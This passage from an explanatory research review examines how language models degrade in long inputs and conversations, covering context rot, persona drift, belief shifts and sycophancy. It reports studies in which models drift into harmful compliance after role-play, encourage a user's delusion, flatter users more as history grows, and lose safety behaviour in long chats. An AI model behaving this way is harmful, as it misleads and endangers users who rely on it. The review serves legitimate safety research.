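Models that failed on long texts depended too heavily on the earliest tokens. The models then received 500 more training steps, about 0.1% of the original training, in which they started each text from the state they had reached at the end of a different text. Afterwards, models trained on texts of 2,000 tokens could handle texts of 128,000.

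This is good evidence for the out-of-distribution explanation, because the researchers identified what was unfamiliar and the failure disappeared once training covered it. But most chat models are transformers, which have no such state. A comparable test for them would train two copies of a chat model on the same total amount of dialogue, one on short conversations and the other on long ones.

### Longer inputs, same question

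In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), the best-known early study of long inputs, Nelson Liu and colleagues found that models of the time used information well when it was at the beginning or end of a prompt and poorly when it was in the middle. Newer experiments have found drops in performance that the position of the information can't explain.

Chroma's 2025 report *Context Rot* popularised that term for the decline in a model's performance as its input grows. The company's researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and found that they became less reliable with longer inputs even on simple tasks. Chroma makes a database that developers use to select text for a model's input, so it benefits if people believe that long inputs work badly. Two of the report's three authors, Troynikov and Huber, co-founded the company. Independent researchers have since found similar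 declines.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that longer inputs hurt performance even when models could retrieve all the relevant information perfectly, so failed retrieval can't be the only cause. Across five models tested on maths, question answering and coding, performance dropped by 13.9% to 85% as the input grew, even though the inputs were still well within the advertised limits. The drop was similar when the relevant text came immediately before the question, so distance can't be the main cause either. The paper suggests having the model first recite the evidence it has found, then solve the problem from that.

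Newer models still get worse as inputs get longer, though not all to the same degree. *ATLAS* (2026) compares 26 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, on inputs from 8,000 to one million tokens. For most of them, each doubling of input length up to 128,000 tokens lowered scores by about the same number of points. Beyond that length, the models' scores diverged, and some dropped abruptly, which a single average over long inputs would hide.

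In *ATLAS*, models that reason before answering scored higher on average at every length than models that don't, and they lost a smaller share of their performance as length increased. Because they started higher, they could still lose just as many points between 128,000 and one million tokens.

All these declines occurred with the text still in the input. A model can also fail because the software has removed the text, and the two failures look alike to a user. Bianchi and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judge whether statements about a dialogue were true. The models had context windows of about 4,000 tokens, and the beginning of any dialogue that didn't fit was cut. Both models were accurate on statements about the text they received and much less accurate on statements about the text that was cut, though GPT-4 often indicated that it lacked the information. The human participants did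 equally well at all dialogue lengths, but they could look back at the complete dialogue, so the study doesn't really compare human and machine memory. The paper appeared in October 2026, but the models and their small windows are several years old.

### A hundred turns of bookkeeping

Şenol, whose sharded maths problems ended after nine turns at most, ran a second study with conversations of 100 turns. In each turn, the user reports changes to a budget, a warehouse, a laboratory experiment or a project schedule, and asks a question. For example, the user might report in turn 7 that warehouse B received 40 crates of a part, and ask in turn 8 how many the warehouse now holds. A program calculates the correct answer to each question.

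Questions often get harder as a conversation goes on, which would lower accuracy even if length had no effect. Şenol therefore set the difficulty in advance. He first tested each model on single questions, then chose easy, medium and hard levels for that model based on the results. The levels differed in, for example, the number of changes in a message and the amount of irrelevant text that came with them. Some conversations stayed at one level, and others changed level on a fixed schedule.

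Each model completed the 30 conversations twice, once with the full history and once with only the new message and a correct summary, written by the program, of the current state. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Model | Full history, turns 1–5 | Full history, turns 6–20 | Full history, turns 21–100 | State summary, turns 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.61 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
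| Llama-3 70B | 0.60 | 0.31 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.08 | 0.71 |

Over all 100 turns, accuracy was between 0.52 and 0.59 higher with the summary than with the full history. Harder questions can't explain the collapse, because it also occurred in the conversations that stayed easy. In those conversations, accuracy after turn 20 was 0.10 to 0.14 with the full history and 0.82 to 0.86 with the summary.

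However, although the questions stayed equally difficult, answering them from the full history took more steps. The model has to work out the current stock from every change since the first turn, while the summary gives it the right figures. If a model handled each change correctly 97% of the time and an answer depended on 50 changes, it would get only 22% of such answers right, even if the length of the text did no harm. The summary also removes the model's earlier mistakes. Şenol acknowledges that the experiment can't separate these causes, and he didn't run a version with the user's messages alone.

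Cut-off text doesn't seem to explain the collapse in accuracy. Replies were limited to 2,048 tokens, and Şenol counted those that hit the limit as missing rather than wrong. The histories grew to tens of thousands of tokens. If he used the original Llama 3 70B, which accepts only about 8,000, its later histories can't have fitted. But GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 12B accept about 128,000, and their accuracy collapsed just as early.

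All three models date from 2024 or early 2025, and none was among the strongest even then. Using weaker models was partly deliberate, because a model that answers nearly every question correctly can't be calibrated. Gemma 4 31B, a stronger open model, was excluded because it did too well even at the hardest levels. The study therefore doesn't show whether current leading models would collapse similarly, and testing them would require harder questions.

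### Coherence as a warning sign

Developers can't measure a deployed model's accuracy during a chat because they don't have the right answers. Şenol therefore retested the warning signs from his maths study, including coherence (a lack of contradictions in the reasoning) and stability (similar wording in repeated answers).

GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 0.61 to 0.08, while its coherence fell only from 0.54 to 0.47 and its stability rose from 0.94 to 0.98. Once the model has the wrong number of crates, it can reason from that number without contradicting itself. The share of repeated answers that agreed fell from 0.79 to 0.64, but long after most of the accuracy was lost.

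Automatic alarms based on these scores weren't reliable either. In one test, where the difficulty changed partway through some conversations, a coherence alarm detected 11 of 18 changes for Llama-3 70B but also went off in 6 of 12 conversations without a change.

A single conversation also contains too little data to reveal a moderate decline. Even if a product could mark each answer right or wrong, the smallest drop it could reliably detect from an average over recent turns would be about

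δ = (z_{1−α}·σ₀ + z_β·σ₁) / √(m·W).

W is the number of turns in the average, m is the number of conversations pooled, and σ₀ and σ₁ measure how much single results vary before and after the drop. The z values come from the normal distribution and depend on the accepted rate of false alarms, α, and the desired chance of detection, β. If accuracy starts at 80% and the average covers 20 turns, the smallest detectable drop, with 5% false alarms and an 80% chance of detection, is 24 percentage points for one conversation and 10 for six. Checking after every turn creates more chances for false alarms, and correcting for this raises the 24 points to 38.

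The collapse with the full history was larger than that, but it began in the first turns, before a monitor could establish a baseline for accuracy. Şenol recommends storing the current state outside the transcript and sending it with each request. For example, an app could keep the Lisbon budget in a ledger, though this works only if the ledger is correct. His summaries came from a program that made no mistakes, and he expects summaries written by a model to work less well.

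### Conversations in which length did little harm

In January 2026, Neergaard and colleagues published a test in which longer conversations often helped. Three small models, Phi-4-mini, Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-7B, answered 999 yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset, with the option of saying "I don't know". Each question came either alone or at the end of a conversation of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. The earlier turns contained procedural confirmations, talk about related subjects, references to invented things, or attempts to mislead the model.

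The ratio of correct to incorrect answers rose with conversation length for Phi-4-mini in all four kinds of conversation and for DeepSeek in three. For Qwen2.5, it rose after procedural turns but fell after misleading ones, where the model also answered "I don't know" less often. Longer misleading conversations contained more attempts to mislead, so the drop may come from those attempts rather than from length.

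A model's ratio of right to wrong answers can improve even when it answers fewer questions correctly. For example, if it goes from 60 right and 40 wrong to 45 right, 25 wrong and 30 unsure, the ratio rises from 1.5 to 1.8. This may apply to Phi-4-mini, which said "I don't know" more often in longer conversations. DeepSeek's improvement is also hard to interpret, because with no earlier conversation only 24% of its definite answers were right, which is worse than guessing. The extra turns may just have helped it to answer in the expected way.

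*CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) tested models that carry out requests by calling software functions. Llama 3.1 405B appeared to do better in longer conversations, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large declined only after ten user turns. Only 25 examples came from conversations of 11 or more user turns, so a score of about 33% on them has a margin of error of roughly 18 percentage points.

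The researchers also suspect that the improvement is an artifact of their method. At each turn they gave the model a history in which every earlier step was correct, so a longer conversation gave it more correct examples to learn from in context. In real use, the history would include the model's own mistakes.

*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, on 200 real conversations. The models predicted how the people in the conversations felt and which replies those people preferred. No model's overall score differed significantly between conversations of up to six turns and longer ones. However, only 38 of the conversations had more than six turns and none had more than 11, so the result doesn't show much about long conversations.

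When the models judged whether the chatbot's replies had certain qualities, their accuracy fell slightly over a conversation, from 86.6% in the first third to 83.2% in the last. The researchers suggest that the subject had drifted or the exchanges had become more ambiguous. The later replies may have been harder to judge for those reasons, so this decline isn't clear evidence of a length effect either.

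### Length and the number of steps

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) tries to separate the effect of text length from that of the number of steps in a task. Agents carried out tasks of 2 to 32 steps with their normal history, a shortened history, or a history padded with extra text. Each time the number of steps doubled, the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), fell by 0.44 with the normal history, 0.69 with the shortened one and 0.40 with the padded one. At these rates, an agent that succeeded 90% of the time at 2 steps would succeed 61% of the time at 32 steps with the normal history and 36% with the shortened one.

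The paper concludes that the number of dependent steps, rather than the length of the context, causes the decline. Extra text didn't make the decline significantly steeper. Putting all the steps into a single prompt lowered the starting point but left the rate of decline about the same, so splitting the work over many turns wasn't the cause.

This is evidence that long tasks are hard for reasons other than length. But the padded agents did worse than the normal ones at every number of steps, so the extra text seems to have done some harm, even if it didn't do more as the task grew. Shortening the history can remove information that the agent needs, so the steeper decline with a shortened history doesn't show that long histories are harmless. Clearing old rounds usually helped in the maze and other tasks of Wan and colleagues.

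The amount of work, the length of the text and the number of the model's own mistakes also all grew in Şenol's conversations. Researchers could vary these separately in a chat about the Lisbon budget. They could add unrelated messages without changing the budget, change the budget more often without making the chat longer, or correct all the model's earlier calculations and leave everything else the same. Sinha and colleagues did something similar in their addition task, and found an effect of length even with no mistakes in the history.

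## Changes of belief, manner and safety behaviour over a long conversation

Even a fairly short history can be out-of-distribution if training hardly covered that kind of exchange. Suppose the Lisbon user comes home and asks the model whether it enjoyed planning the trip. The user dismisses every cautious answer as a script, and later writes that nobody else understands them so well. A developer has good reason to train a model on questions about hotels, but may have few examples of the twentieth turn of a conversation like this one. The model's reply may continue the pattern already in the chat, or one from its earlier training text, such as stories about machines that come to life.

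### Long chats with Bing

Early testers tried the chat model in Microsoft's search engine Bing in February 2023. In *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the first week, Microsoft reported that the model could become repetitive in sessions of 15 or more questions, and that users could provoke it into unhelpful replies in the wrong tone.

Microsoft gave two explanations for Bing's bizarre chat behaviour. One was that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering. The second, quoted in Engadget's *Microsoft explains Bing's bizarre AI chat behavior*, was that the model tended to reflect the tone of the user's messages. A bad-tempered exchange of 15 questions may come to only a few thousand tokens, so its tone could well have mattered more than its length.

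In a second post under the same title, Microsoft limited chats to five turns per session and 50 per day. It said that most users found their answer within five turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Such a short limit prevents both problems, so we can't tell from it which explanation was right. When Microsoft began to relax the limits, it wrote in *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions* that its internal testing would not typically produce such long and intricate sessions. The chats were therefore unfamiliar to Microsoft's testers, but we can't infer from this how rare they were in the model's training data.

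### Fading instructions

Developers often set a chatbot's manner in the system prompt, at the start of the input. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested how long such instructions last by having two chatbots, each with its own instructions, talk to each other. LLaMA2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds.

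Li and colleagues attribute part of this to attention decay, in which the instructions receive a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows. They proposed split-softmax, a lightweight method to counter it, which compared well with two strong alternatives.

When two chatbots talk to each other, the history also contains many examples of the other speaker's manner. Some of the drift might therefore come from copying, which models do readily even in ordinary dialogue.

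### Measuring the usual manner of an assistant

A chat model also has a usual manner when the system prompt is empty. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for it in the internal representations of three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in the role of 275 characters, including a consultant, a bard and a ghost, and also as itself. For each role they averaged the representations over the model's replies, keeping only replies that expressed the role. The axis is the difference

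v = (average as itself) − (average over the roles it fully played),

and the position of a new reply is its projection ⟨h, v⟩, where h is the reply's average representation. A high value means that the reply resembles the model's usual manner.

The researchers also looked for the direction along which the roles differed most, without using information about which replies were the assistant's. This direction was close to v in all three models, with consultants and reviewers at one end and bards and ghosts at the other. Pushing the representations away from the assistant end made the models more likely to claim a human life story or an invented name, which is good evidence that the axis affects behaviour.

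Lu and colleagues studied drift by having other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to their usual position in coding and writing conversations, but moved far from it when the user worked through emotional problems or discussed the nature of AI. The same happened whichever of the three models played the user.

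Low positions tended to follow messages that pressed the model to reflect on itself or describe its experiences, disclosed emotional distress, or asked for writing in a specific voice. Practical questions and requests for edits kept the position high. Some of this movement is harmless, since a user who asks for a rougher, more ironic voice wants the model to leave its usual one.

It is less clear whether drift builds up from turn to turn. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in the model's position, but for only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the last reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message and not on its previous position. However, a message about grief usually follows others about grief, so the latest message also carries information about the earlier ones.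 Sending the same message after different histories would be a better test.

One of their conversations suggests that drift can reverse. The user first told Qwen to play an information broker involved in insider trading, and the model's position dropped. The position returned to the normal range after several ordinary requests for explanations. Qwen had consistently complied with earlier harmful requests, but it then refused the next one in half of the repeated runs.

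### Limiting the movement

Lu and colleagues also tried to hold the models in place with activation capping, which changes the representation h at each token as follows:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

If v has a length of one, the threshold τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the formula adds 2v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, nothing changes. The researchers set τ at the 25th percentile of the projections in their role experiment, which was close to the average when the model responded as itself. They applied the cap in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

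On prompts that gave the model a harmful role, capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and the threshold using these same tests, so the benefit may be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

They then replayed some conversations that had gone wrong. In one, the user came to believe that they were developing a new theory of AI sentience. Qwen told them they were "touching the edges of something real", even after the user mentioned that their family was worried. With capping, Qwen was more cautious and didn't encourage the delusion. In another, Llama recognised a simulated user's messages as signs of a mental health emergency only with capping.

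The replays used the original user messages word for word. A real user might have written something else after a more cautious reply, so the conversation could have turned out better or worse than it did in the replay. Real users may also behave differently from the models that simulated them. None of the three models tested was among the strongest.

Poor coverage in training is a plausible reason these conversations cause drift, but Lu and colleagues didn't examine the training data or test whether more training on such conversations would remove the drift.

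### From one role to unrelated misbehaviour

A narrow pattern in the history might also change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. Lu and colleagues tested something close to this with two-turn conversations. In the first turn, they gave each model one of the 275 roles and asked an unrelated, harmless question. In the second, they asked one of 440 harmful questions. The second reply was harmful more often when the first was further from the assistant end of the axis, with a correlation between 0.39 and 0.52. Harmful replies very rarely followed replies near the assistant end.

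A correlation of that size leaves at least 73% of the variation unexplained. The role itself also made a difference, since an angel and a demon were about equally far from the usual manner but the demon gave more harmful replies. The system prompt that set the role presumably stayed in the input for the second turn, so the result shows that a role can affect answers to unrelated questions, but not that the model's first reply caused the change.

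Training models on narrow examples can also make them misbehave more broadly. In one experiment in *Conditional misalignment* (2026), the examples were insecure programs that users had requested for educational purposes. Models trained on them had appeared normal in earlier tests, but they misbehaved noticeably when a prompt resembled the training examples. A model can therefore pass tests with ordinary prompts and still behave badly in a particular kind of context. The experiment doesn't show that a few bad examples in a chat would have the same effect, because the training changed the models' weights.

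### Changes of opinion after discussion and reading

Conversations can also change a model's stated opinions. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models a question, gave them a task that filled their context, then asked the same question again. In some tasks, two models from different companies debated moral dilemmas or whether to comply with a risky request, or one tried to persuade the other over ten rounds. In others, a model read up to 80,000 words by or about a political or historical figure, or researched the subject online, then answered survey questions on topics such as gun control.

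The researchers measured actions as well as opinions. For example, a model might say whether it supports a policy, then choose between tools that imply support or opposition. GPT-5-mini judged which position an action reflected. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model's opinion or action changed.

| Model | Debate: opinion | Debate: action | Reading: opinion | Reading: action | Research: opinion | Research: action |
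|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 | 1.7 | 9.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 | 10.6 | 14.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.1 | 8.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 | 5.3 | 10.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | not tested | not tested | 13.0 | 25.6 | 9.5 | 23.6 |
| Grok 4 | not tested | not tested | 27.2 | 23.3 | 10.8 | 24.7 |

Persuasion affected GPT-5 even more than debate did. Its opinion changed in 72.7% of cases when the other model relied on relevant facts. But Geng and colleagues had picked risky requests that one model complied with and the other refused, and opinions on such borderline cases may be easier to shift. Opinions could also shift towards caution. They note that Claude often refused these requests, which made it more likely to persuade its partner that the requests were harmful.

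Changes in the models' opinions were only loosely related to changes in their actions. After a debate, GPT-5 changed its opinion more than twice as often as Claude, but the two models changed their actions about equally often. Over 2 to 10 rounds of persuasion, most changes of opinion came early, while changes of action kept increasing.

Some of the changes could be chance. GPT-5's political opinions changed in only 1.7% of cases after research, so they must be fairly stable. Actions seem less stable, since Grok 4 changed its action about as often after research as after reading, even though reading affected its opinions much more. The researchers would have had to repeat the question with no task in between to find out how much of the change was chance.

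However, the models' opinions moved towards the politics of the text they had read, a pattern that chance can't easily explain. The shift was larger for conservative texts, probably because the models started out leaning progressive and had more room to move towards conservative views.

To find out which parts of a text mattered, the researchers masked the sentences most closely related to each survey topic. Masking had no consistent effect, and they conclude that a text's general framing matters more than specific information about the topic. Grok 4's results for three conservative texts only partly support this conclusion. Its opinion changed in 90% of cases with the full text and in 83% to 90% with up to 200 sentences masked, but it also changed in 90% of cases with only the 50 most relevant sentences. Either those sentences or the rest of the text was apparently enough to change its opinion.

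### When a change is warranted

A model can be right to change its answer. If the Lisbon user mentions a bad knee, the model should reconsider a hotel at the top of a steep street in Alfama. But if the user only repeats five times that Belém is further from the centre than it really is, the model has no new reason to agree.

Let e stand for the facts and reasons in the history, and s for everything else, including repetition, tone and the model's own earlier guesses. For a question q, unwarranted drift is the difference between

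p(answer | q, e, s) and p(answer | q, e).

Researchers could estimate how much of a change in answers comes from the arguments rather than the conversation by collecting the arguments from a debate, presenting them once in neutral wording in a new chat, and comparing the answers with those given after the debate. Geng and colleagues didn't run this comparison, so some of GPT-5's 54.7% may be a sensible response to good arguments. Nam and colleagues produced reversals by planting an opposing view as the model's own earlier reply. Those reversals look less defensible, because a model's earlier opinion isn't independent evidence.

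The two parts are harder to separate when the question is about the user. A user who repeats a preference for quiet hotels is showing the model how much quiet matters to them. On the Bayesian account of in-context learning, twenty turns of flattery are also good evidence that the next turn will be flattering, so a model can predict the conversation well and still give poor advice.

### Agreement with a familiar user

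In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues from MIT and Penn State had 38 American college students each use a chatbot based on GPT-4.1 Mini for two weeks in one continuous conversation. The students wrote an average of 90 messages, and the histories averaged about 34,000 tokens. The researchers used these histories to test two types of sycophancy.

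Agreement sycophancy means excessive agreement or flattery. To measure it, the researchers took ten personal conflicts in which readers of a Reddit forum had decided the poster was in the wrong. They removed identifying details and had five models answer. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong. The models answered with no conversation history, with a student's history, or with a short memory profile that a model had written from that history.

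| Model | Sycophantic replies with no history | Change with user's history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 points | not significant |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | not significant | not significant |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the full conversation it came from. But only the profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply. Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may matter more than the information about the user. They could have tested this by giving the models the instruction with another student's profile or an empty one. OP-Bench also found more sycophancy with memory than without it.

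As a control for the full histories, the researchers joined unrelated synthetic conversations up to the same length. These contained nothing about the student, yet they raised agreement sycophancy by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama. Much of the effect of the real histories may therefore have nothing to do with the user. Llama's figures are less certain because the researchers excluded contexts that made it produce gibberish, including 38% of the students' histories.

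Strictly speaking, the changes in the table describe only the eight participants who were neither men nor liberals, because they come from a regression with separate terms for the effect of context on each of those groups. The separate terms weren't statistically significant, so the average effect across all participants may be similar, but the exact figures call for some caution.

Perspective sycophancy is when a model reflects the user's viewpoint too much. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini suggested government policies on subjects such as immigration and taxes, with and without a student's conversation history. The student then rated how closely each suggestion matched their politics on a scale from 1 to 4. Including the history did not by itself make a significant difference to the ratings, but suggestions matched the student's views more closely when the model could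 also describe those views accurately. Ratings were about 0.4 points higher for Claude and 0.24 points higher for GPT-4.1 Mini when the model described the views very accurately than when it couldn't guess them.

The two types seem to have different causes. A model needs information about a user to adopt their politics, but it can become more agreeable after a lot of generic text. The study compared complete histories with no history, so it doesn't show how either type grows over the two weeks.

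### Safeguards in long chats

In *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025), OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". For example, it said, ChatGPT might correctly refer a user to a suicide hotline at first, but give an answer that goes against its safeguards after many messages. OpenAI gave no figures for how often this happened.

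In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* described a new test made of difficult long conversations, which the company had selected because models were likely to fail in them. OpenAI estimated that its latest models remained over 95% reliable in these conversations. This result is much better if the figure refers to whole conversations than if it refers to individual replies. If 95% of replies were safe and failures were independent, only 36% of conversations with 20 replies would contain no failure.

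OpenAI later tested a different problem, in which a request seems harmless unless the model considers earlier messages. According to OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), new training improved safe responses in long conversations by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. The company didn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

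The history influences the model too much in the first problem and too little in the second. A product that kept only the last few messages might avoid some drift but would also lose earlier warning signs. For separate conversations, OpenAI stores short safety summaries, which it uses only when there is a serious concern. In its tests, the summaries scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, and users had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with and without them.

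All of these figures come from OpenAI's tests of its own models. The clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 replies for the October report provide some outside judgement, but they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. Their reviews also compared models on difficult conversations in general and didn't isolate the effect of length.

### Whether drift levels off

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, argue that drift doesn't keep growing. They measured how far a model's predictions were from those of GPT-4.1, which read the same history and had the original goal:

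D_t = KL(q_t ‖ p_t),

where q_t is the tested model's distribution over the next tokens at turn t and p_t is GPT-4.1's.

In one task, models rewrote a passage as exactly three formal bullet points over eight turns, while new instructions increasingly asked for a casual style. In another, they played customers of a shop or an airline and had to stick to a given goal. Divergence from GPT-4.1 fluctuated but didn't rise steadily in either task. In the customer task, reminding the models of their goal at turns 4 and 7 lowered average divergence by 6–12%, and an LLM judge's ratings rose from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4 out of 5.

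Dongre and colleagues explain the stable level by a restoring force that pulls the model back after it has strayed. To test this, they fitted the line

D_{t+1} − D_t = a + b·D_t,

and interpreted a negative b as evidence of such a force. The estimated equilibrium is −a/b. For Llama 3.1 8B without reminders, a was 29.2 and b was −1.43, which puts the equilibrium at 20.4.

However, b can be negative without a restoring force. If divergence were independent noise with a fixed average and variance σ², an unusually high value would still tend to be followed by a lower one. The change from one turn to the next would have variance 2σ² and covariance −σ² with the current value, so b would be −1 and the line would explain half of the variance in the change. Without reminders, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 70B had slopes of −0.96 and −1.05, and the line explained 49% of the variance for each. These results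 are what we would expect if nothing carried over from one turn to the next.

With reminders, Llama 3.1 8B had a slope of −2.44. If that were accurate, each departure from the equilibrium would be 44% larger than the last and in the opposite direction, so the model would never settle. Eight turns are probably too few to estimate the slope well. The experiments show that divergence didn't grow over those turns, but they give little support to the equilibrium explanation.

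The result also doesn't contradict most of the work on changing beliefs and manner, because the researchers measured different things.

| Study | What the researchers compared the model with | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Dongre and colleagues | GPT-4.1 reading the same history | Rewriting and simulated customers, about 8 to 10 turns |
| Lu and colleagues | Its own usual manner | Coding, writing, emotional problems and the nature of AI, up to 15 turns |
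| Geng and colleagues | Its own earlier answers | Debate and persuasion, up to 10 rounds; reading and research |
| Jain and colleagues | Its own answers with no history | Two weeks of ordinary use |

If a long conversation made both the tested model and GPT-4.1 more flattering, the divergence between them could stay the same. Dongre and colleagues study the loss of information from the context, which they distinguish from departures from intended values. Their tasks were also practical jobs with clear limits, like editing a passage about photosynthesis or returning a keyboard, and Lu and colleagues found little drift in tasks of that kind.

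Even when drift levels off, it can settle at a bad level. The simulated customers were stable without reminders, but their ratings stayed below 3 out of 5. In the persuasion experiment, GPT-5's opinions changed early and then stabilised, but by then it had reversed its position on most of the questions.
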